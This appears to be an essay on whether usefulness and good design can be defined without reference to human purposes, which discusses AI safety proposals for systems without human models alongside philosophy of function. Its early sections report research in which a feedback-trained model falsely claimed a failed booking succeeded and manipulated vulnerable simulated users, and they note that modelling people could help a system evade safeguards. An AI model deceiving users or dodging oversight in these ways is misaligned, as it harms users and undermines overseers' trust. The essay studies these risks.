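# Whether usefulness and design quality can be defined without reference to human purposes

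## Why ask whether usefulness can be defined without people?

People judge tools, machines and ideas partly by their usefulness and design quality. A door handle is useful if it lets someone open the door, and well designed if it does this easily and keeps doing so for years. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such standards describe only the object or also the people who use it. The disagreement has mattered to some AI safety research since about 2019, because some researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems that know as little as possible about people. Such a system might work on mathematics, materials or machines. But if "useful" always means useful to somebody, it is hard to see how the system could aim at useful work.

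### Human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the fullest case for such systems. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. They define a human model as a representation inside an AI system, built in or learned, of what people want, think, approve of or do. Their example is a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguish what this program predicts from people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, since people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. Much safety research nonetheless relied on models of this kind, because nobody knew how to write human values down directly.

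Today's chat systems appear to form models of their users without being designed to. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took what three open language models had inferred about a user from a conversation and compressed it into 128 numbers, covering 13 attributes such as education and trust in AI. They then edited the numbers and wrote them back into the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three, the edits flipped 78% of answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. Changing the user's apparent intent also changed whether a model refused the same harmful request. The edits were fairly imprecise, since they also flipped an average of 37% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the other attributes.

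The editing matters most in that experiment, because reading alone proves little. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits a 2024 study whose probes read users' age, gender, education and social class from a model's internal activity with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Simple counts of words and letter sequences, with no language model involved, predicted the same attributes about as well. The earlier scores therefore cannot establish whether the model represented its users.

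### Why leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that people can audit a system's work more independently if the system knows little about what they approve of. Their other reasons concern what a system could do with its knowledge of people, and the first is manipulation. A good psychological model would make it much easier for a system to hide its activity or get round a safeguard, because it would help the system work out what mistakes people make and what they overlook. They write that modelling people is very close to manipulating them in the space of possible designs.

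*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to this. The researchers trained a language model to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In a booking task, it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users' harmful desires, even when only 2% of users would reward this. It identified those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. The simulated users were language models, and the researchers had written the gullible ones to sound gullible, so real people might be harder to tell apart. Still, a program that designs door handles from loads and dimensions receives no user ratings, so it would not be rewarded for manipulating users in this way.

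The second reason is bugs. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that if a programming error makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal, the result is probably less harmful when the goal was to solve puzzles than when it encoded what people care about. They offered this as a toy example, but something similar happened on a small scale during the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce whatever people rated worst. The same error flipped a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. Because the instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. The model could produce "maximally bad output" only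 because its reward carried information about what people found bad.

Kumar and Garrabrant give three further, more speculative reasons. A system that holds an accurate copy of human values gives outsiders something to threaten. A detailed enough simulation of a person might suffer, and mistreating it would then be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And a system that predicts goal-directed creatures might grow goal-directed parts of its own, though they think this adds only a little risk.

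A forerunner of the idea is *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. It describes an AI that its builders keep from modelling minds beyond an approved level of detail, and that remains extremely good with "material objects and technology". A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety, and adds that a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has something deeply wrong with it anyway.

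### STEM AI and its uses

Evan Hubinger, also then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that its reasoning stays within this sandbox. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefits, but points out that a model that stays within the sandbox could still build other models that don't.

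Hubinger rates all eleven proposals on two measures of safety and two of competitiveness. The measure closest to usefulness is "performance competitiveness", meaning whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He considers this one of STEM AI's biggest sticking points, because confining the system to technical problems could massively limit what it is good for. But he also thinks the economic benefits of protein folding and nanotechnology could easily exceed those of any other form of advanced AI. STEM AI might be a perfectly acceptable substitute if people want advanced AI for cures and materials, but it does badly if they want help making the next AI safe. It is the only one of the eleven that cannot do alignment work, because aligning an AI with people requires reasoning about them, and STEM AI's safety depends on never doing so. It might even make matters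 worse by giving the world technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to control.

Hubinger questions how many of the jobs people care about are technical, but he assumes that the system can do something worthwhile in those that are. Protein folding makes this assumption look safe because the problem comes with a test of success (whether the predicted shape matches the real one), and someone has already decided that the answer matters.

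Interest in narrower systems has continued. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats limits on generality as one way to reduce risk. Its example is a future self-driving car that drives better than any human but poses a negligible risk of escaping control, because it can do little else. Even a system this narrow may need to know about people, since the car has to predict what pedestrians will do.

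Technical ability is no longer the main doubt about the proposal. OpenAI released a broad range of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Keeping a system ignorant of people is harder. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained on human text and video to be far more likely to form models of humans than one trained in an artificial environment, and the leading systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human text.

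### The objection

Kumar and Garrabrant listed "Usefulness" first among the difficulties with their own proposal. Systems that model people can draw on human preferences for information about what would be useful. Without that source, someone has to turn each useful task into a well-specified one that doesn't depend on people, either by hand or with the help of other systems that don't model people. Explicit objectives are also fragile, since they usually leave out something that people care about. Even if a system mastered theorem proving or manufacturing with atomic precision, it wouldn't be obvious how to get from there to a better future. A machine that can place every atom can make any door handle or any lump of brass, but that ability doesn't determine which would be more useful.

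They say only that the way forward is unclear. A stronger objection holds that there is no way forward, and it runs as follows.

1. Usefulness is a relational property, one that a thing has only in relation to something else, as a key fits a particular lock. A handle is useful for opening a door.
2. One of the things it relates is a human purpose, or end: the state of affairs that somebody uses the thing to bring about. Someone wants to get into the next room.
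3. To pursue a relational property, a system must model whatever the property relates to.
4. A domain-restricted system, which works only on a subject such as mathematics or engineering and whose builders keep it from modelling people, may not model human purposes.
5. So a domain-restricted system cannot pursue usefulness, and people must judge what is useful on its behalf.

The fourth premise only states the terms of the proposal, so a critic has to challenge another part of the argument. The critic could dispute the first premise on the grounds that a handle's strength and the simplicity of its mechanism are facts about the handle, which an engineer could measure in an empty building. The second premise is open to the objection that a delivery robot may need the door open as much as any person does.

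The way locksmiths copy keys raises doubts about the third premise, which otherwise looks like common sense. The cutting machine traces an old key and produces a new one that fits the lock, though nothing in the machine represents the lock. A defender of the premise will answer that the locksmith, not the machine, is pursuing fit, and that the customer chose which key to bring in. That seems right, but the answer depends on the word "pursue". A system might reliably produce useful things without aiming at usefulness as such, and for many practical purposes that would be enough.

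The conclusion also covers very different amounts of human work. People act as a human filter whether they only choose the problems or sort through everything the system produces, but choosing one problem takes an afternoon, while inspecting ten thousand handles takes months.

### Mentioning people, measuring them and modelling them

The objection is persuasive largely because it treats three claims as one: that a definition mentions people, that someone derived its numbers from people, and that the system using it represents people. American accessibility rules for door handles show how some of these claims can be true without the others. According to Corada's *Door and Gate Hardware*, an online guide to the rules, a handle must work with one hand and without tight grasping, pinching or twisting of the wrist. It must take no more than five pounds of force to operate and sit between 34 and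 48 inches above the floor. Levers can meet these requirements, but round knobs fail because they have to be twisted.

The clause about wrists mentions people, while the clause about height mentions only inches and a floor. But a measurement can be based on people without mentioning them. *Chapter 3 Operable Parts*, a guide from the U.S. Access Board, the federal agency responsible for the standards, recommends 20 to 36 inches for things that children aged three and four must reach, and 16 to 44 inches for those aged nine to twelve. These ranges are based on children's bodily dimensions. Someone who saw only "20 to 36 inches" would find no mention of children, although even bare numbers reveal a little about their origin, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede.

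Whether the system represents people is also a separate question. A program can work out a handle's height and the force it needs from a drawing, and compare them with the limits, without any model of what people want or think. A program that must design the handle customers will rate highest does need such a model, because it has to predict their ratings.

The wrist clause is an intermediate case. The Access Board calls operation with a closed fist a reliable test of usability, and a rig could press the lever with a fist-shaped block. Knowing the shape of a fist would not help a system deceive the fist's owner. But if the program must also predict how people with a weak grip will move, it has begun to represent what people do, which the definition of a human model includes. A system can also represent people when no rule mentions them, as the chat models that Holmov and colleagues examined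 seem to do.

The second premise of the objection is about what usefulness is, and at most it shows that a full definition must mention people or take its numbers from them. The ban in the fourth premise applies only to what the system represents. The objection therefore depends on the third premise to connect the definition of usefulness to what the system must represent. That premise looks weak in the case of handle heights, because a specification seems able to replace the missing human model. A specification is a written statement of requirements precise enough for anyone to check a candidate against it without further judgment.

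It worked because people had thought of the requirements beforehand, though not all at once. A straight lever can meet every rule above and still catch a coat sleeve. Corada's *11B-404.2.7 Door and gate hardware* explains that California's fire marshal requires certain levers to curve back to within half an inch of the door so that they don't snag the clothing of people on their way out. A program can check the half inch without information about coats or people hurrying out of a burning building, but it is much less clear that it could have identified the need for the rule without that information.

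## Is "useful" always a relation to somebody's purpose?

Someone might object that a straight door lever that catches sleeves is a bad lever only if people in coats have to get through the door. This objection assumes that usefulness is a relation and that one of the things related is a human purpose. The two assumptions are easy to confuse, but philosophers' work on the words "useful" and "good" supports the first much better than the second.

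### Hume's question

Hume, in *Why Utility pleases*, the fifth section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), calls usefulness "only a tendency to a certain end". One of his examples is a building with exactly square doors and windows, which he thinks would hurt the eye because squares suit the human figure badly and the building is there to serve people. He also thinks a ship with a wide, swelling prow looks better to anyone who knows a little about sailing than a ship with a geometrically regular one, because regularity would go against the laws of mechanics. In both cases the practical end matters more than a neat shape, but the builder has to know how tall and wide people are, while the shipwright mostly has to know how water behaves.

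The word "tendency" also matters, because usefulness depends on what a thing would do, even if it never does it. Hume says that one peach tree is better than another because it produces more or better fruit, and that it would deserve the same praise if snails had eaten the peaches before they ripened. The handle on a fire exit is likewise useful in a building that never catches fire, and an engineer can test it without waiting for a fire.

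Hume then asks, "But, useful? For what?" and replies, "For some body's interest, surely." He asks about an end but answers with a person who has an interest in it. He justifies this step by saying that nothing can please us as a means if we don't care about the end, which is a claim about approval. Hume wanted to explain why people praise useful characters even in enemies and in strangers who died two thousand years ago, and he concluded that they must care about interests other than their own. He may well be right about praise, but a person who doesn't care whether a door opens can still see that the handle opens it.

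### Four places

Usefulness is a relation with four parts: a thing *x* is useful for an end *e*, in circumstances *c*, to a user *u*. People rarely state all four. "Salt is useful in winter" gives the thing and part of the circumstances, and the listener has to supply the icy roads and the crews who clear them. When someone carrying two bags says "That's useful" about a lever, they specify only the thing.

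A change in any of the other three places can reverse the verdict. Levers are better than round knobs for getting through a door with full hands, but knobs are better for keeping a dog out of the kitchen. A steel latch that works for decades indoors may seize within a year on a boat. A handle 48 inches from the floor suits most adults but is no use to a three-year-old. The user need not be a person, since dogs and delivery robots can also use levers. A calculation can describe each of these users by its reach, grip and force.

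"Useful" can relate several things even in a sentence like "This is useful", which mentions only one of them. *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness* (Coffey, 2014) gives a simple example of how that happens. "Is in front of me" needs only one noun to make a sentence, just as "is brown" does, but it plainly expresses a relation. Grammar alone therefore doesn't settle whether "useful" or "good" describes the thing by itself.

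### What "good" needs

Philosophers have written far more about "good" than about "useful", and the objection needs both words because it covers good design too. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), proposed a test for adjectives of this sort. It asks whether the adjective survives a change of noun:

- This is a red car, and a car is a machine, so this is a red machine.
- This is a big flea, and a flea is an animal, so this is a big animal.

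The inference about the car is valid, but the one about the flea isn't. "Red car" splits into two separate facts: it is red, and it is a car. Geach imagines seeing that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it was a good car this way, because nobody can see that a thing is good before knowing what it is. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" and "good" attributive. He concludes that a thing can only be good or bad as a particular kind of thing.

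Judith Jarvis Thomson sharpened the test by changing the kind instead of widening it. *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) discusses her example of a good tennis player who also plays chess. It doesn't follow that this person is a good chess player.

Geach holds that "good" has a definite standard once it is attached to a noun, so it is neither vague nor a matter of taste. He compares it with "the square of". No single number can multiply every number to give its square, yet each number has exactly one square. Likewise, no single description fits both good knives and good stomachs, but each has its own standard. Someone who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could explain what makes a good wicket for batting, and calling a man a good burglar does not recommend him. Geach says that "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply a standard, so on his view the instruction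 "make something good" is about as incomplete as "write down the square".

The noun doesn't always set the standard for what counts as good, however. The first object of a new kind has no established noun, and a brick can be good for propping a door open without being a good anything in particular. Thomson (1999) covers such cases in *Goodness and Advice*, where she argues that all goodness is goodness in some way, and that being good of a kind is only one of the ways. A thing can also be good for use in making cheesecake, good for England or good for the tree in her backyard. The question of whether St Francis was better than chocolate has no answer, because the question leaves out the way in which he might be better.

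Thomson gives two accounts of good tools, which differ in a small but important way. In *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good*, Thomson (1992) groups good hammers and good butter knives under "equipment goodness", meaning that they are good for achieving some purpose *P*. This formula doesn't restrict who has the purpose. In the 1999 lectures, the test of a fountain pen is how well it does what people who want such pens typically want them for, so people's wants determine what *P* is. Once that purpose is settled, whether a pen leaks, tears the paper or runs dry after a page is something that, as Thomson says, we find out all the time.

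### Raising the probability of an end

Stephen Finlay's book *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) gives the relation a more exact form. Laskowski (2014), in *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat*, explains the idea by way of "tall". LeBron James is tall for a basketball player and the philosopher Derek Parfit was tall for a philosopher, but "tall" doesn't have two meanings. It has one meaning with a gap in it, which the context fills. Finlay thinks that "good" has a gap for an end. To say that it is good that an editor used a certain computer is to say, roughly, that using it made it more likely that the film got edited. With *p* for the use of the thing, *e* for the end and *c* for the circumstances, *p* is good for *e* when

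P(*e* | *p*, *c*) > P(*e* | not-*p*, *c*).

The left side is the probability that the end is achieved if someone uses the thing, and the right side is the probability that it is achieved if nobody does. Suppose people carrying boxes get through a door on the first try 95% of the time if it has a lever and 60% of the time if it has a knob. If those are the only choices, fitting the lever is good for getting boxes through, and the 35-point difference is one measure of how good it is.

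For tools, Finlay's formula is slightly too broad. By the arithmetic of probability, if *p* makes *e* more likely, then *e* also makes *p* more likely. Chrisman, reviewing *Confusion of Tongues*, worries about this in the case of morality, where helping the needy may make it more probable that someone lives morally, and vice versa. Similarly, if a door handle's brass has worn smooth, the handle is more likely to work easily, since people use easy handles more, but sanding down a stiff handle won't loosen it. An engineer therefore has to ask what would happen if somebody fitted this handle and changed nothing else. With that causal amendment, Finlay's formula is a reasonable account of the "tendency" that Hume had in mind.

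Chrisman also notes that Finlay's probabilities include subjective likelihoods as well as objective chances. This could make the definition refer to a person again, because a subjective likelihood is someone's degree of confidence. But for a latch, the chances can be estimated by a machine that works it a hundred thousand times and counts the failures.

The objection depends most on what Finlay means by an end. According to Chrisman, he uses the word as a technical term for "any proposition conceived as a potential outcome", whether or not the agent wants it. This makes the relation very easy to satisfy. Chrisman points out that Finlay's account of "ought" seems to imply that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake, because if we assume that he will count them, it is certain that he will. By the same reasoning, a lump of brass is perfectly suited to the end that this lump of brass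 should exist. Coffey, who also defends a relation to ends, denies that anything can be good relative to itself. Even with that restriction, the lump is good for something, since it would make a fair paperweight. Almost everything is good for some end, so a system that aimed only to be good for some end or other would have almost no guidance.

### Could something be good without being good for anything?

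A critic of the first premise could reply that some things are simply good. G. E. Moore built his *Principia Ethica* (1903) on this idea, and his defenders have found weaknesses in Geach's case against it. Pigden's *Geach on 'Good'* (1990) gives the example of a nuclear missile, which many people think is bad, even evil, though it may be an excellent missile. They don't mean that it is a bad missile, and the word "artefact" is too general to supply another standard, except perhaps efficiency, which the missile meets. So "bad" seems to have a use that doesn't depend on a noun to supply the standard.

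Tucker's *Simply Good* uses an example that Thomson discussed to show that an adjective can depend on a noun in some sentences and stand alone in others. A famous philosopher needn't be famous, so "famous" fails Geach's test, but Barack Obama is famous without qualification. Tucker agrees with Thomson that no single property belongs to everything that is good in some way. Such a property would belong to everything, because a thing that was otherwise good in no way would still be good as a counterexample. He argues that Moore's intrinsic goodness is a different property, the value a thing has because of its own nature and not relative to a person, purpose or kind.

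Almotahari and Hosein have tried to repair the argument against plain goodness. They reason that if plain goodness were a property, we could think about it, and so could express it by saying "this is good". We could then also express it by saying "this is a good K", for some kind K. But "good K" always means good as a K, so there is no such property. The step from "this is good" to "this is a good K" looks the most doubtful. Pigden had already suggested that calling something a "good missile" in the plain sense would mislead people, because they would naturally judge the thing as a missile. That would explain why nobody uses the phrase that way, even if the plain sense exists.

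The dispute is still open, but it matters little for tools. Tucker grants that being good as an umbrella or good for cutting the lawn is relative to a kind or a purpose, and nobody in this debate suggests that an umbrella is good on its own. Pigden's missile example is a reason not to measure design by plain goodness, because the missile's design is excellent but the missile, on the view he describes, is evil. Improving its guidance would improve the design, even though it would quite possibly make the missile worse overall.

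Plain goodness could also settle which ends are worth pursuing, whatever anyone happens to want. In Moore's system, a means gets its value from the intrinsic value of what it causes. But Moore held that intrinsic goodness can't be defined, and Tucker agrees, so it is hard to see how anyone could turn it into a test a machine could apply. Pigden defends only the claim that the word "good" can mean Moore's property, and doesn't think anything has that property.

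### An end, or a human end?

The first premise therefore holds for tools and designs, which are useful or good relative to an end. The second premise adds that this end is human, but neither Geach's test nor Finlay's formula supports that.

Geach notes that calling a chess move good does not appeal to what the player wants, and a father who is trying to lose to his daughter may have reason to avoid the good moves. People invented chess, so its end has a human origin, but a program can find good moves from the rules and the definition of checkmate without any information about the inventors. A bird's nest is good if it holds the eggs and keeps off the rain, and there were good nests before there were people. (Whether the end is then the bird's or comes from natural selection is a question for theories of function.) Thomson likewise observes that watering her lawn would be good for the lawn,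 apart from being good for her.

A defender of the second premise has a fair answer, which is that these are examples of "good" and the premise was about "useful". Waves sort the sand on a beach by the size of its grains, and they are good at it. It would be strange to call them useful for it until a builder comes along who wants sorted sand. "Useful" does seem to suggest that somebody has the end in question. If so, to call a thing useful is to make two claims:

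1. In circumstances *c*, the thing tends to bring about *e* when *u* uses it.
2. Somebody has *e* as an end.

This seems the best way to understand Hume's question and answer. It also shows that the second premise does little to support the objection, because only the second claim refers to people, and nearly all of a designer's work goes into the first. Suppose the owner of a building specifies that a latch must open under five pounds of force on the lever, do so a hundred thousand times, and still work at twenty below zero. The force stands in for the user and the temperature for the circumstances. A machine can then rank a thousand latches by how well they serve that end, and nothing in the ranking or the reasons for it refers to anybody. The owner's wish makes the best latch useful, in the full sense of the word, but doesn't affect which latch is best.

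This works only for ends that can be stated without mentioning people, and many ends in design can't be. In *The varieties of good design*, Ylirisku and Arvola take six kinds of goodness from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, ranging from the technical to the hedonic (roughly, what is pleasant), and discuss them in relation to six traditions of design. These traditions include engineering design, but also ergonomics, usability and experience design. If the end is that visitors should enjoy using the handle, a written statement of that end still has to mention the visitors.

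Even where the end is purely mechanical, somebody has to choose it, and the way people talk usually hides the choice. Laskowski reports that, on Finlay's view, when a speaker calls something good without saying what for, listeners assume by default an end that the speaker or the audience wants. Laskowski adds that others take the default to be a moral end, and that the theory of meaning doesn't itself settle which ends are available. If Finlay is right about the default, a domain-restricted system asked for "a useful latch" would need a model of humans to work out what the speaker wants, but it wouldn't need one if it were given the three requirements above.

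Neither the requirements nor more engineering would explain why anyone should want that latch. When someone asks "Why should I?", Geach thinks the only relevant answer appeals to something the questioner wants. The owner wants the latch to open so that people can get out, and wants them to get out because they might otherwise die. At each step a further end justifies the one before, and a latch that meets the written end can still fail the further one, as the straight lever did when it caught a sleeve. A similar question arises in science about which results are worth having. A test rig can show that the lever is better for full hands and the knob is better against the dog, but it can't show which matters more in a particular kitchen, so someone has to tell the designer about the dog.

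## Can a thing's function be fixed without anyone's intentions?

A designer would need less instruction if an object itself determined its function, meaning what it is for as opposed to everything it happens to do. A latch holds a door shut but also clicks and wears a groove in the frame, and a heart pumps blood but also thumps. If a system could work out from the structure or history of latches that their function is to hold doors shut and not to click, it could define a good latch as one that performs its function well, without referring to anyone's wishes.

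Philosophers have explained function in four main ways: by what people intend, by what a part does in a larger system, by a thing's history, and by plans for using it. The hardest test for all four is explaining how a thing can fail to perform its function and still have it. A latch with a snapped spring, for example, is still a latch and still for holding the door shut. An account that can explain this separates what a thing does from what it should do, which provides at least a minimal standard of quality.

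### What people intend

On the simplest account, a thing's function is whatever its designer meant it to do. A latch that lets the door swing open malfunctions because somebody meant it to keep the door shut. Users can also give a thing a function. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so telling the time is its function, even though nobody put it there for that purpose.

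This account gives a clear standard of malfunction, but the standard always comes from a person. It also attributes functions too freely. De Ridder's (2006) *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* gives the example of a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks and fails. The account gives the heart no function unless God designed it.

Kroes and Meijers (2002) argue in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* that anything engineers design has both a physical structure and a function that refers to what people intend, so a description that leaves out either is incomplete. They reason that physics has no concept of function, that things can perform their functions well or badly, and that judging performance as good or bad makes sense only where there are agents with intentions.

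The claim about physics is hard to fault. De Ridder discusses Kroes's example of the Newcomen steam engine, in which steam condenses in a cylinder, air pressure pushes the piston down and a beam rocks. This shows that the engine can drive a water pump, but not that it is for driving one. De Ridder points out that an electric guitar can smash loudspeakers, though that isn't what guitars are for. He also says that nobody could learn from studying hearts alone that pumping blood is their function rather than just something they do. What a thing can do depends on its make-up, but its function also depends on its surroundings, its history or its users.

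The claim about "well" and "badly" is more doubtful, because a diseased heart pumps badly even though nobody intended it to pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that intentions play no role in biological function. Either "a bad heart" is just a manner of speaking, or some standards of performance don't come from minds.

### What a part does in a system

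Cummins leaves intentions out because organisms and brains have no designers. He starts from the way scientists explain a complicated ability, which is to break it down into simpler abilities of the parts and show how they fit together. An assembly line can build a product because each station does one simple task, and that task is the station's function on the line. More exactly, *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* manages to do *G*, when

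1. *x* is able to do *F* in *s*, and
2. the analysis adequately explains the ability of *s* to do *G*, partly by the ability of *x* to do *F*.

Both the heart and the latch can be analyzed without reference to a person. For the heart, *G* is carrying oxygen, food and waste around the body, and *F* is pumping. For the latch, *G* might be the door's ability to stay shut in a wind and open when something presses the lever, and *F* is moving a bolt in and out of the frame.

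But *G* could be almost anything. The heart also contributes to the noise of the circulatory system. Cummins replies that explaining a noise by smaller noises is hardly worth doing. He thinks an analysis is more interesting when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation explains more of the whole's ability. He admits that this is a matter of degree. Millikan (1989) points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that, by Cummins's definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, as part of the water cycle, though clouds have no purpose. A latch's click may likewise contribute to a house's ability to wake its owner when a burglar comes in. Cummins's method can find each part's contribution to an ability, but somebody must first pick the ability that matters.

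Cummins's account also has difficulty with malfunction. It requires a thing to be able to perform its function, so a latch with a snapped spring has lost its function rather than failed to perform it. Cummins accepts that people sometimes say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't, but he thinks they are talking about somebody's intention. Millikan thinks this misses the central point about purposes, which is that things can fail to fulfil them, as when a can opener won't open cans but is still a can opener.

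A defender of Cummins could reply that abilities depend on conditions. A failing heart may pump enough blood with medication, and a worn latch may catch if someone slams the door. Each still has its function but needs more help than usual to perform it. This seems right, and it even suggests ranking latches by how little help they need. But it assumes there is already a standard for how much help is normal.

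### Where the thing came from

A thing's history could determine what is normal for it. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of *X* is *Z* when *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* is a result of *X*'s being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump, and latches are there because they hold doors shut.

The word "because" causes problems, however. Cummins had argued that what a heart does can't explain why it is there, and that a latch is on the door because a designer believed it would work, whether or not it does. Millikan avoids the difficulty by looking at earlier hearts and latches. Roughly, a thing has *F* as its "proper function" if it meets either of two conditions:

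1. It is a copy of earlier things that did *F*, partly thanks to the features it copies, and it exists because they did so.
2. Something that itself has the function *F* produced it, and normally does *F* by producing things like it.

A heart meets the first condition. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and pass on the genes for making hearts. A heart too diseased to pump still has that ancestry, so pumping is still its function and it is failing. This standard of malfunction doesn't depend on any person or on averages. Millikan notes that a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, even though attracting one is its function.

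The latch is less straightforward. An ordinary latch meets the first condition, because a factory copied it from latches that held doors shut and sold well. The first latch of an entirely new design has no such ancestors, so it gets its function under the second condition, from the designer's intention. Millikan argues that intentions have proper functions of their own, which come from a similar kind of history. If she is right, history explains the designer's purpose too, but anyone who wants to know what the new latch is for must still find out what the designer intended. Even the ordinary latch has its ancestry only because people kept buying latches, so a system that learned what latches are for from their history would be learning from a record of human choices.

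On Millikan's account, if an accident produced a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart would have no history. Millikan accepts this consequence. She compares the heart to fool's gold, which people can also mistake for the real thing even when they know what "gold" means. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, but it matters little for judging quality, since the double's heart would do as well as the original's in any test of pumping.

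Millikan (2021) calls arguments over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless" and treats both her notion and Cummins's as useful in biology.

### Plans of use

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, object that the existing historical theories don't fit some basic facts about how people use and design artefacts. Their own proposal, the ICE theory, is named after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories (Houkes and Vermaas, *The ICE-function theory*, 2010). It starts from a "use plan", a series of actions, including handling objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, someone puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds and so on.

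On this theory, a person is justified in saying that a latch's function is to hold the door shut when three conditions are met. First, the person believes that the latch can do this and that the plan for using the door works partly because it can. Second, the person can justify those beliefs, perhaps only by citing the packaging. Third, the person either passed the plan on to others or learned it from someone, along with the assurance that its designer held the same beliefs.

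The same object can therefore have different functions in different plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller when someone takes an occasional high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner when someone takes a low dose every day to prevent clots. The tablet's chemistry is the same in both cases, so a chemist who studied only the tablet couldn't tell which function it had. The theory doesn't cover a heart in its owner's chest, because nobody has a plan for using it. A surgeon who transplants a heart does have a plan for it, but the heart was pumping long before the surgeon made that plan.

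The theory leaves room for malfunction because a justified belief can be false. The owner can be right about what the latch is for without knowing that its spring snapped overnight. The case is harder once the owner finds out, because nobody who knows about the broken spring can still believe that the latch works. De Ridder notices the same problem with a telephone whose microphone a practical joker has removed. His solution is that the user can still believe that the telephone *should* be able to carry a voice, given what its designers told people. This standard of malfunction is workable, but it depends on the designers and what they said.

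### Parts and wholes

Engineers often talk as if a thing's physical make-up gave it its function. Vermaas found that the ICE theory can accommodate this for components, whose functions an engineer can ascribe from physical structure alone, but not for whole artefacts. To ascribe a function to a whole artefact, the engineer has to consider what its users want to achieve and what they do to achieve it.

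Identifying a component's function differs from identifying the whole device's function because the engineer is the one who uses the component. Suppose an engineer has to build a latch whose bolt slides out by itself and withdraws when something presses the lever. The engineer uses the spring by assembling it with the bolt and the case so that the latch can do this. The engineer needs only the drawing and some mechanics to see that the spring's function is to push the bolt out. Saying what the whole latch is for also requires thinking about people who want to go through a door and have it stay shut behind them.

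The description of the spring still implicitly involves people. Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, argues that a full description of a device includes its users' goals and actions as well as its structure, behaviour and function. A purely physical description "cloaks" the goals and actions, but somebody took them into account when deciding what the latch had to do.

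The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises an objection to treating intentions as secondary, even for components. Components can malfunction, and it is widely held that malfunction can only mean that a thing fails to do what someone intended. If so, a system would need information about intentions even to recognise a faulty spring.

In simple cases this doesn't follow. Suppose the bolt needs a push of four newtons to overcome friction, but the weakened spring gives only two. Anyone who knows what the latch has to do can calculate that the spring is too weak. Intention only sets the requirement for the whole latch, and the rest follows from mechanics. De Ridder defends a similar division, in which an explanation of how an artefact works can "pass the buck" to a theory of function for claims about what the artefact ought to do.

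Redundant parts are a harder case. Suppose the latch has two springs, either strong enough alone, and one snaps. The latch still works exactly as before. If the designer added the second spring as a backup, the break is a fault that someone should repair, but if the spring was left over from an older model, the break hardly matters. The mechanics are the same in both cases, so here the objection seems right. Still, the only thing missing is a further requirement on the whole latch that specifies whether it must keep working after one spring fails.

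### Good at its function, bad as a product

In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) denies the assumption made so far, that a good thing is one that performs its function well. He accepts that artefacts have both a physical and an intentional side, but thinks Kroes, Meijers and their colleagues wrongly reduce the intentional side to function.

One of his examples is the Tricho System, a device from the 1920s that used X-rays to remove unwanted hair. Clients received a four-minute dose to the face, often every week for several months. The device performed its function very well, but it was a terrible product because some clients developed skin damage and cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration banned it in the 1940s.

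Other differences in quality have little to do with the user. The British firm W&T Avery introduced a shop scale in 1983 and replaced it in 1986 with one that did the same job. The new scale had four main components instead of eight, and workers could assemble it by adding every part from above. This made it cheaper to produce, with less stock to store and fewer things that could go wrong. An engineer who knew only that the scales were for weighing goods would see no reason for the redesign.

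Vaesen gives two arguments against including these qualities in the function, for example by saying that a razor is for removing hair *safely*. The stronger one is that there is no limit to the things a device should not do. An electric shaver should also not electrocute its owner or be very loud, and a description of its function that included every such requirement would be useless. His other argument is that if safety were part of the function, the Tricho System and the razor would have different functions, each would be good at its own, and nobody could say that the razor was better. This is not very convincing, because one can compare both devices against the same end, such as a smooth face with healthy skin, even if their functions differ.

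### Adaptation

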